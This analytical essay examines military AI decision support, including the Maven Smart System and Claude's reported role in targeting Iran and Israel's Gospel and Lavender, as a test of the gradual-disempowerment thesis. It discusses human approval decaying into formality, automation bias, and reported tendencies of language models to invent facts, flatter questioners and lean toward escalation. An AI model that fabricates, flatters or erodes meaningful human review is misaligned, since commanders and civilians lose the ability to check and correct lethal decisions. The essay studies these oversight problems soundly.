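# Military AI decision support as evidence about gradual human disempowerment

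## What gradual disempowerment predicts for armed forces

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states through many small steps of AI adoption, without a sudden AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops the idea mostly for labour markets, culture and government, in a future where machines outperform people at nearly everything. Military targeting is a narrower case, but armed forces already use AI systems to find, rank and propose targets, while people formally approve the strikes. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. It did so through the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform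 for intelligence and targeting, which Palantir built. Targeting is therefore one of the first places to check whether people can keep formal control while losing actual influence.

### Decision support and the targeting cycle

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and proposes options or targets to a person, who formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning has since let developers train them on data instead of writing every rule by hand. The paper separates systems that process intelligence, for instance by translating intercepted speech, from systems that nominate targets. A nomination is a person, object or place put forward as a possible target and awaiting review. Israel's Lavender, which scores people by the inferred likelihood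 that they pose a threat, nominates targets. Errors in either kind of system can lead to a wrong strike, but a system that nominates targets also takes over part of the choice of whom to attack.

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through identification, checks on legality and collateral damage, and approval, to the strike and the assessment of its effects. Doctrines divide it into different phases. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has six. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several doctrines into four: setting objectives, developing the target list, executing the mission and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones.

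*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of how the software is used in targeting. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. Then the target prepares to move, and the analyst asks again for options limited to the aircraft and weapons already on station. The new option uses a munition with a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target will escape against the added danger to civilians, and the commander decides.

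That last step is formal approval, a human sign-off that the procedure requires whether or not the person examined the evidence. The people in the example do examine it, but by then the software has ranked the targets, matched weapons to them and estimated the harm, and the commander chooses among the remaining options.

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Blanchard and Bruun place such weapons in the execution phase alone, whereas decision support runs through several phases. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, while the same mistake in a decision-support system kills only if a person acts on it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support. Rosen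 and Anderson-Samways attribute this omission to what they call a flawed presumption that decision-support systems preserve human judgment. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction between the two can blur in use, and that over-reliance can turn the human into a "passive approver".

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and without any guarantee. They see two reasons. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, boycotting or striking, and institutions need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff offices. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people, and deliberate steering also weakens. A strike, for example, costs an employer little when machines can replace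 the strikers. Where institutions already reward harmful outcomes, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Problems in one domain spread to others, as when companies use economic power to obtain favourable laws. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

Competition keeps firms and states moving toward human disempowerment. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that gives it up, and a state that relies on people for its defence risks falling behind one that relies on machines. This can happen without any AI seeking power or any person planning it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the same end state, in which humans keep nominal authority but lack effective influence, from a single AI system that rationally pursues human welfare without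 any competition. So if human approval in an army had become a formality, that alone would not prove that competition was the cause.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to states. Drawing on Charles Tilly, they argue that states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers pushed them towards mass education and wider political rights. Their comparison case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and answers less to its citizens because it taxes them less. Autocracies also depend on people, since even a totalitarian government must staff its police, intelligence services and army.

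Armed forces restrain a government in two ways. The government cannot antagonise them too much, or harm the population they come from, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Their members can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Automated surveillance and autonomous military units weaken both restraints. A ruler has reason to welcome this, because an AI system under the ruler's control does not build its own power base or challenge orders out of conviction. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a parallel argument about bargaining, in which institutions protect a weak party by ensuring that the strong party would lose a lot in a conflict. That protection lasts only while those losses stay large relative to what the strong party can produce.

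Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, life may be comfortable and safe. Elections continue and politicians still pass laws, but they turn to AI systems for advice on what to pass, how to write it and even what the law currently is. Under absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or the means to live, and the state bypasses human input, which it treats as a source of error and delay. Only relative disempowerment has a plausible counterpart in present-day targeting. An officer who signs target nominations without any independent way to check them is in much the same position as the politicians who turn to AI for advice on laws.

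In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the argument to armed forces. They expect military leaders who compare systems on speed, efficiency and lethality to conclude that AI should replace human operators, and they add that holding back may come to look irresponsible. Militaries also face political pressure to adopt AI. In June 2026, President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt it faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

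Fujimoto and Benz use Stanislav Petrov as an example of what an armed force might lose. Petrov was the Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to notify the leadership. He correctly judged the warning false; sunlight on clouds had triggered it. Petrov refused to believe a machine, whereas Kulveit and colleagues have in mind a soldier who refuses to obey a ruler. Targeting needs both kinds of refusal, and one could weaken without the other.

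### Five predictions for targeting

Fujimoto and Benz note that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about whole societies and made no forecasts about target lists. The five predictions below are therefore extrapolations from their argument, and a reader could accept the argument but reject any of them.

*AI systems will do a growing share of the work.* The prediction covers the kinds of work AI does as well as the amount. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes AI systems that determine which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach commanders. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, calls for AI agents in decision support "from campaign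 planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it. It would count against the prediction if AI's share levelled off, or if armed forces tried automating some stages and then handed them back to analysts. This is the weakest of the five tests because enthusiasts for military AI also expect AI's share to grow.

*Formal approval will stay in the procedure but change fewer outcomes.* Armed forces have good legal and political reasons to keep requiring a human signature, but the need for speed gives them reason to put less time and effort into the review behind it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure and complexity may make oversight "more formal than meaningful". The test is how different the strikes would be if there were no approvers and every nomination went through. The prediction fails if reviewers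 reject or change a substantial share of recommendations (a high override rate) and most of the ones they stop are wrong. A low override rate is weak evidence on its own, because a very accurate system would produce one too.

*The human capacity to check will decay.* Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect repeated deference to erode operators' ability to make complex assessments themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues add that organisations stop investing in skills they expect to automate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence in which delegation erodes human capacity, people without that capacity cannot contest decisions, and decisions nobody can contest become irreversible. Any of these steps could fail to occur. Delegation would not erode capacity if analysts regularly worked without the software and did as well as their predecessors,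 or if a headquarters spent the hours it saved on closer checking.

*The ability to refuse will weaken.* Thirty reluctant analysts will slow down a target list that takes a hundred to produce, but if software cuts the number needed to five, a commander can replace them all the same day. Splitting the work between software and a few reviewers may also leave nobody with a decision large enough to refuse. Evidence against this prediction would be cases in which people refuse to approve strikes, the strikes do not happen, and the people who refused are not punished or bypassed afterwards. An absence of reported refusals would prove little, because it could mean agreement, fear or secrecy.

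*The change will be hard to reverse.* *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a scale of effective human agency from 0 to 1 and notes that a low score describes only one point in time. Permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic way to regain influence. A return to slower review after a scandal or ceasefire would be evidence against this prediction if it lasted into the next war without crippling the force. If an army's approvals had become a formality but its analysts still had their skills and its procedures could still change, it would have a serious but ordinary, fixable problem.

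### Three other explanations

AI may improve human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the United Nations in 2025 that decision support may help avoid or reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use it appropriately. This is plausible for a system that shows the person choosing a target a forgotten report about a hospital. Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency running Maven, called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, quotes the remark and replies that the presence of a human does not guarantee judgment suited to the context. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that opaque systems and automation bias (following a machine's wrong advice when the person could have known it was wrong) can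 degrade the judgment that legal compliance depends on. An essay in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) calls the American model of humans working with AI unrealistic about how people think and interact with the technology.

These claims describe tendencies, and the ICRC's depends on good design, so they can all be true of different headquarters. If the tool account is right about a particular headquarters, its staff should catch more errors after adopting AI, and its commanders should be better able to explain individual strikes.

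Power may also move between people. Automation reduces the analysts' influence, but the commander who once waited for their work now gets a list on demand. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that control over weapons has always lain in a hierarchy and a chain of decisions, so even if one person approves without real judgment, others in the chain may still exercise control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which very powerful AI that faithfully serves its owners lets a few people dominate everyone else. Power could even move outside the army. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a state that keeps a human nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the options and the model's behaviour.

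In each case some humans gain influence, which matters because Kulveit and colleagues are worried about the influence of humanity as a whole, not that of analysts. If a commander tightens the rules, for instance by lowering the number of civilian deaths the force will accept in a strike, and the strikes change to match, then control has moved up the hierarchy rather than away from humans. A decline in soldiers' power to refuse orders can't distinguish these two outcomes, because a ruler who no longer needs willing soldiers gains roughly what the soldiers lose. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' own passage on the security forces describes rulers gaining power in this way.

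Ordinary wartime permissiveness is another possible cause. Armed forces under pressure have accepted thin evidence and high civilian casualties without using software. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes a trend in which warring parties use humanitarian law, which was written to protect, to justify destruction, and presents claims of AI accuracy as a new form of it. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on technical performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgment. If permissiveness is the main cause, reviewers should be as hasty with targets that analysts found by hand as with those from a machine, and should slow down for both when the orders change. Software and permissiveness could also reinforce each other if, as Human Rights Watch fears, the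 standard of civilian protection gradually falls as states get used to reduced human judgment.

### The objection that people push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the gradual scenarios on different grounds, arguing that they contain only positive feedback, which speeds a process up, and leave out the negative feedback that slows or reverses it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters contested the use of AI in their 2023 labour dispute. Jedlička also objects to the picture of a uniform global rollout, since American, European and Chinese institutions differ enough to send AI down different paths at different speeds. Jedlička applies the historian Alex Roland's image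 to weapons, saying that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

The criticism about feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and cultures could keep one another in check, and they answer that using one to fix a problem in another can just move the problem. If a state supports citizens whose labour nobody needs, the citizens come to depend on the state and lose a source of influence over it. They also propose regulation and taxes on AI revenue, though they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. They hardly discuss how people would organise against disempowerment and whether they might win, and they mention revolt mainly as something an AI-equipped security apparatus could prevent.

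Jedlička's historical cases do not quite fill the gap. They show that resistance arises, but Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The cases also come from societies whose governments depended on human workers and soldiers, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove. The dispute is therefore about whether people will push back while institutions still need them.

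There are few openings for pushback inside an armed force. Soldiers work under orders and target lists are secret, so pressure has to come from legislatures, courts, allies or suppliers. Some has come from the US Senate, where a panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). But a panel's vote is an early step in making law, and there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means (Tan, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Rules written for weapons can also leave out decision support entirely, as Directive 3000.09 does.

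The point about uneven adoption holds up better. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, compares three models of military AI procurement and treats wartime Ukraine as a separate case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the US military can transform itself soon, especially where AI has to run physical autonomous systems, although it grants that Maven is already speeding up targeting in Iran. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those who hold back fall behind, and this happens faster in war than in trade. It is unclear whether that pressure will eliminate the differences in adoption. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts it, so some years of drift in several armies would fit both views. Evidence would favour Jedlička if armed forces repeatedly gave reviewers back their time and authority after errors or protest.

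### From one sector to a civilisation

If all five predictions came true in several armed forces, that would support the mechanism, provided the evidence also showed that people lost influence because the forces needed their judgment less and because restraint put them at a competitive disadvantage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate stage, in which people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Such teams, of which a targeting cell is one example, could win on efficiency even if their output drifted away from human values.

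The wider conclusion, that humans are gradually being disempowered across society, also requires similar losses of influence in the economy and in culture, and these losses must reinforce one another and be impossible to reverse. An armed force belongs to a state that still depends on taxpayers and, in a democracy, on voters, and a parliament can order slower targeting. An army that automates its target lists also still needs people. Wood and colleagues report that maintenance alone requires many personnel, and mechanics and pilots keep the leverage that analysts may have lost.

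Armed forces are also an unrepresentative sample. Competition between them is harsher than between most institutions, and secrecy and obedience weaken the usual correctives, so the mechanism should appear there early if it is real. Finding it there would therefore be little evidence that it operates in hospitals or schools. It would be a bigger problem for the theory if the mechanism were clearly absent, though a defender could still argue that the laws of war give armies an unusual reason to keep people in charge.

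Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring each domain and also watching for feedback between them. For the military, that means looking at effects beyond headquarters, such as whether domestic police forces adopt the same software, or whether governments go to war more readily once they need fewer people willing to take part.

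## How a target passes through the Maven Smart System

Maven began as a way to review drone video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that some of the footage was never reviewed. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel then working at the Pentagon, proposed using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to screen the footage first. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, the idea won approval through a demonstration in which a model, trained by a start-up for $120,000, put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Project Maven started in April 2017, and Cukor ran it until late 2021.

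Maven's first users, special operators in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the software's marks flickered on and off because it assessed each video frame separately. A contractor then worked alongside the analysts and helped them tune it, even deciding whether a mark should be an open box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm picked out a person in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong.

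Google, an early partner, withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir built the interface that became the Maven Smart System. The project's aims also widened. In a March 2026 talk transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, explained that good detection models had helped one person in a long chain, while the rest of the operations centre still worked with whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. The developers therefore rebuilt the chain around the software. The army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field, had licences.

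Manson told Hendrix that the people building the system counted six points in the decision cycle that involved a person. With Maven, computers replaced the person at three of them, and at a fourth the person became a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike. The count, which dates from 2023 and 2024, fits the prediction that AI will do a growing share of the work, but it doesn't show how much judgment each of the six points had required.

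### From sensor to nomination

In 2024, Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals. CSIS's industry contacts say the number has grown significantly since. The software puts the data on one map, where users can switch layers on and off. People decide which feeds to connect, and anything those feeds don't cover is missing from the map.

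Old or wrong data can also get through. The school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day of the Iran war had stood inside a military compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). An outdated record could have shown it as part of a military site. In an older example from Manson, US troops in Afghanistan in 2001 were calling in a strike when their device ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. Software that merges feeds will pass on an error like this unless another source contradicts it and somebody notices.

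Computer vision then searches the images. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a targeting officer describes the process for satellite images. After a satellite passes over, an algorithm scans its optical or radar images for classes of military equipment, such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The results appear in real time on the whole staff's screens. According to Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang's *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure.

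The software thus determines which objects get a box. Detection models typically give each candidate a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which a box appears. A low threshold fills the screen with false alarms, and a high one hides real objects. An analyst can reject a wrong box, but an object the model missed has no box to review. If the model misses a launcher, the army loses a target. Marking the launcher but missing the family beside it is more dangerous, because a reviewer who is checking boxes may not look at the rest of the picture.

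Next, imagery analysts validate the label by accepting or rejecting the detection, which an artillery intelligence officer also sees. The analysts' answers also help improve the model. A correct label establishes only what the object is, so the staff decide whether to attack it by comparing it with guidance the commander approved earlier. This guidance covers the most valuable kinds of target, the standards a target must meet and the ways to attack it. In Stanley's demonstration, three mouse clicks then turn the detection into a nomination on a shared target board.

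Human checking could easily become a formality here. Kraus quotes an officer who described reviewing the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Like a low override rate, the remark is weak evidence by itself, because the detections may have been right. However, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. On another occasion, soldiers saw that a change in the weather had degraded an algorithm and worked with the developers to improve it. To notice these problems, they needed some idea of what the software should have found.

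### From nomination to strike

The software then compares the weapons within reach. In Stanley's demonstration, it ranks them by fit with the commander's guidance, time to target, fuel and munitions, and users can adjust these criteria. The top match could reach its target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Users can choose a different weapon, but the ranking will mislead them if a unit has moved or run out of ammunition and nobody has updated the record. The criteria in the demonstration don't include expected harm to civilians, so a headquarters that used this ranking would have to assess that harm separately.

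The request goes up the chain of command through Maven. The approver can refuse it, wait, ask for more information or choose another weapon. Sensitive targets go through a special review. In a January 2023 exercise, the 18th Airborne Corps showed it could complete this review within two hours. The approver mostly sees what was added to the file in earlier steps, and so can miss whatever was left out.

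After approval, the order goes to the army's fire-control software or to an air operations centre. In the same exercise, the corps sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and a B-52 dropped live bombs in North Carolina. Maven had already sent orders to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. By early 2024 the link to fire control was part of real operations. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes a five-person team in Qatar that used the link, with a Maven field representative sitting beside them to help them use the software effectively.

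Finally, sensors observe the effects, and the assessment goes back into Maven. The demonstration ends with a target more than 95 per cent destroyed and no collateral damage. An assessment like this mainly tests whether the weapon worked. If an analyst had mistaken a civilian lorry for a launcher, the drone camera would still show a destroyed vehicle, and the staff might record a success.

### What language models added

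In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Claude has so far powered Maven's language-model functions, but the Pentagon has ordered its suppliers to remove it after a dispute with Anthropic. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, such as lorries visiting the same building every night. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures without explaining how they were measured.

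CSIS reviewed Palantir's unpublished documentation, which describes more modest functions. One tool works with documents that users upload, another provides assistants with information specific to the organisation, and a third lets staff build functions without writing code. A separate feature helps with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

Palantir's own publicity describes a more ambitious workflow. In a 2023 demonstration of functions that were then still planned, an analyst asks about battlefield conditions in plain language, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. In a March 2026 blog post, an AI agent takes in detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. Batir's account makes it plausible that officers now work this way, but demonstrations cannot establish how often they do or how good the recommendations are.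 The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin provides some evidence from outside Maven, describing an army pilot in which another language model, CamoGPT, reduced the staff's workload and sped up preparation for targeting meetings.

Accounts of the Iran war differ on how much Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry write that it generated and prioritised targets. Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that the language models speed up the processes that allow a quick decision, and do not find targets through computer vision. Both accounts could be right if Claude drafted and ranked target nominations using detections from other models. Central Command has confirmed that it uses a variety of AI tools, but it has not named Maven.

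How much Claude did matters because its errors are harder to check than those of a yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the picture. If a language model reports that traffic around a building resembles that of a missile unit, the claim may rest on thousands of detections, and rechecking them would use up the time the model had saved. Manson also mentions invented facts, a tendency to agree with the questioner and studies in which models leaned towards escalation. Manson describes one safeguard in which the AI checks its answer before giving it, but this doesn't make the answer easier for a person to check.

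### How accurate the detections are

According to Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate and human analysts were 84 per cent accurate. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that in the same year Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran Maven's computer vision, claimed that its models met or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Both statements could be true if they refer to different models, objects or conditions.

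Accuracy varies widely with conditions. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The Modern War Institute (2026) explains that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in conditions like those of their training. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how Maven performs in any particular war, and it is also two years old.

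More recent official statements cover accreditation, speed and volume. In 2025 Whitworth's agency said it had accredited two models, one of them in Maven, under new evaluation criteria (MeriTalk, *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*). By that November its models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*. Neither speed nor volume shows the error rate. Even if a model halved its error rate, marking five times as many objects would give analysts two and a half times as many wrong detections.

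The 2024 comparison also tested analysts and the software separately, whereas in Maven analysts check the software's output. Analysts who are right 84 per cent of the time on their own might catch most of the software's mistakes, or they might start to accept them. Assessing human control requires comparing the software's accuracy on its own with the accuracy of the software and analysts together.

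### What is left for the approver to decide

Suppose an area contains 200 enemy vehicles. The feeds cover 150 of them, 90 score above the threshold, analysts accept 70, and the ranking puts ten at the top of the board. A commander who studies those ten can refuse to strike any of them, but has had no say over the other 190. Information that would give the commander a reason to refuse can be lost in the same way. If no feed records that a building has become a clinic, the commander sees no conflict between the strike and the law.

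Nadibaidze and colleagues use "cascading effect" to describe how early uses of AI influence later decisions about force. Drawing on Israel's reported use of AI, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that using software to identify, select and nominate targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. On this view, formal approval could change fewer outcomes even if approvers were as careful as before.

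Commanders have always chosen from what their staff put in front of them. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. When software takes over some of the filtering, commanders lose the chance to ask an analyst why a site is missing from the list and argue about the answer. But the search may become easier to repeat, because staff can lower the software's threshold and run it again, whereas a large team of analysts could not easily redo its work. Manson adds that Maven tags every piece of data, so investigators could trace how a strike came about, provided the military lets them.

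It also matters who makes the early choices. A commander who decides which kinds of target are most valuable still exercises human control, probably with more effect than by signing nominations one by one. But developers and specialists far from the headquarters may set the training images, labels and detection thresholds, and the commander may not know what they are. One could test where control lies by changing the commander's guidance and the model's settings separately, then comparing how much each changes the list of nominations. If the settings matter more and nobody at the headquarters understands them, the approver has lost influence to people outside the chain of command, or to a model whose behaviour nobody chose.

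### What happens to the time saved

Cukor's case for Maven is that analysts used to have very little time to think. He estimated, in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Stanley recalls people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor founded the project and was estimating from memory, and he has reason to make the old way look bad, but the shortage of human attention was real. In 2022 a single analyst would have needed 85 years to review one day's images from the satellite company Maxar. Without software to filter them, most such images would go unseen, so a missed detection is not always worse than what came before. Many analysts still lack this help. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the US think tank SCSP, criticises American imagery analysis for continuing to rely mostly on human-centred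 workflows.

Whether analysts get more time to think depends on what the headquarters does with the hours it saves. Suppose a target used to take five hours, of which nine minutes, by Cukor's estimate, were analysis. If software cuts data gathering to one hour and the deadline stays the same, the analyst has four hours to think. If the headquarters cuts the whole process to eight minutes, the analyst has less time than before, even if gathering the data takes no time at all.

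The published evidence is mostly about speed. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Whitworth said that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgment, but the gains it cites are in speed and staffing, such as a 20-person cell that matched a far larger one. Neither source shows that analysts examined each target more closely. They could use Maven to do so if their commanders accepted fewer targets than the software makes possible.

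## Target output and pressure to meet numbers

In its earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli military ran short of targets. It kept a "target bank", a list of exact locations of militants and infrastructure. According to The Washington Post, analysts needed at least two independent sources for each entry, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, cites intelligence sources who said that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

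Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, built the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to fill the target bank faster. Hundreds of algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and the Gospel uses their estimates to recommend places to attack, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings. If an analyst accepts a recommendation, a senior officer adds it to the bank. A former military leader told the Post that the image-recognition tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

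Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book about such systems. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, quotes his complaint in the book about a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software that removes the first bottleneck makes the second more obvious, because nominating another target now takes almost no effort but a careful review takes as long as before, so a queue builds up. The headquarters can add reviewers, let the queue grow or ask less of each review. Its commander sees the number of approvals every day but may never learn which targets were wrong, so output is easier to manage than accuracy.

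The military's goal for the Gospel could add to this pressure. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* quotes a press release of 2 November 2023 in which the Israeli military hopes for "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. If a headquarters measures success by agreement, an analyst who rejects a recommendation makes the result look worse. The phrase may only mean, however, that the software should be as good as an analyst.

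*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) estimates how much time military lawyers had to review each Israeli target early in the 2023 war. Israel announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott assumes that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each target about 17 minutes of one lawyer's attention. The number of lawyers is a guess, and Elliott accepts that the military had probably validated some of the targets before the war. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in the comments that not every file requires a lawyer and that well-trained commanders can often apply the rules themselves. The estimate therefore doesn't show that anyone skipped a required step. But if Cox is right, the rules allow more strikes to go ahead without a lawyer's check when there are too many for the legal staff to review.

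*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that by November 2023 the air force was also running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. An intelligence officer told Abraham that the army saved its expensive bombs for important people. The officer also said that "the targets never end", so staff moved on if a strike fell through.

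### What the daily figures count

Reports use "targets a day" for four different quantities: the nominations a system could handle, the nominations it puts forward, the approvals people give and the strikes the force carries out. Suppose a system that can handle 1,000 nominations a day puts forward 400, of which reviewers approve 300 and aircraft strike 200. Only the drop from 400 to 300 reflects human review. None of the figures below is a count of approvals.

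The best-known Israeli figure is for targets nominated. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview quoted by +972 Magazine that there had been times when the military created 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, its new AI-based targets division produced 100 a day. That daily rate is 730 times higher, but the comparison is between a slow year and a day of war. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, gave a lower estimate of the increase in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). He said that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. By his numbers, the software is 50 to 120 times faster than the officers.

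At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, there would have been 1,100 nominations during the 11-day war of 2021. Israel struck 1,500 targets in that war, and Brumfiel reports that only about 200 of them came from the Gospel. A Unit 8200 commander quoted by the Post credited data science with 450. Staff may have left many of the new nominations unused, or the speakers may have been counting different systems.

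Accounts sometimes report nominated targets as strikes. According to a Guardian report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Israeli military said in early November 2023 that its targets division had identified more than 12,000 targets. According to the Post, the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Counts of strikes can also differ. Israel's figure of 3,600 targets in 100 hours is well above the 2,687 that its spokesperson gave for the first five days.

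The equivalent American figures describe capacity. Accounts of Maven give figures of under 100 targets a day before the system, 1,000 with it and 5,000 after language models were added. GZERO Media (2026), citing Katrina Manson, describes the last two as the number of targets the system could "process". The increases match the tenfold and fivefold gains in speed that an anonymous official described to Manson, so all three figures may come from one person's estimate. *Point, click, destroy* reports a much lower actual output for an earlier version of Maven, which found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022.

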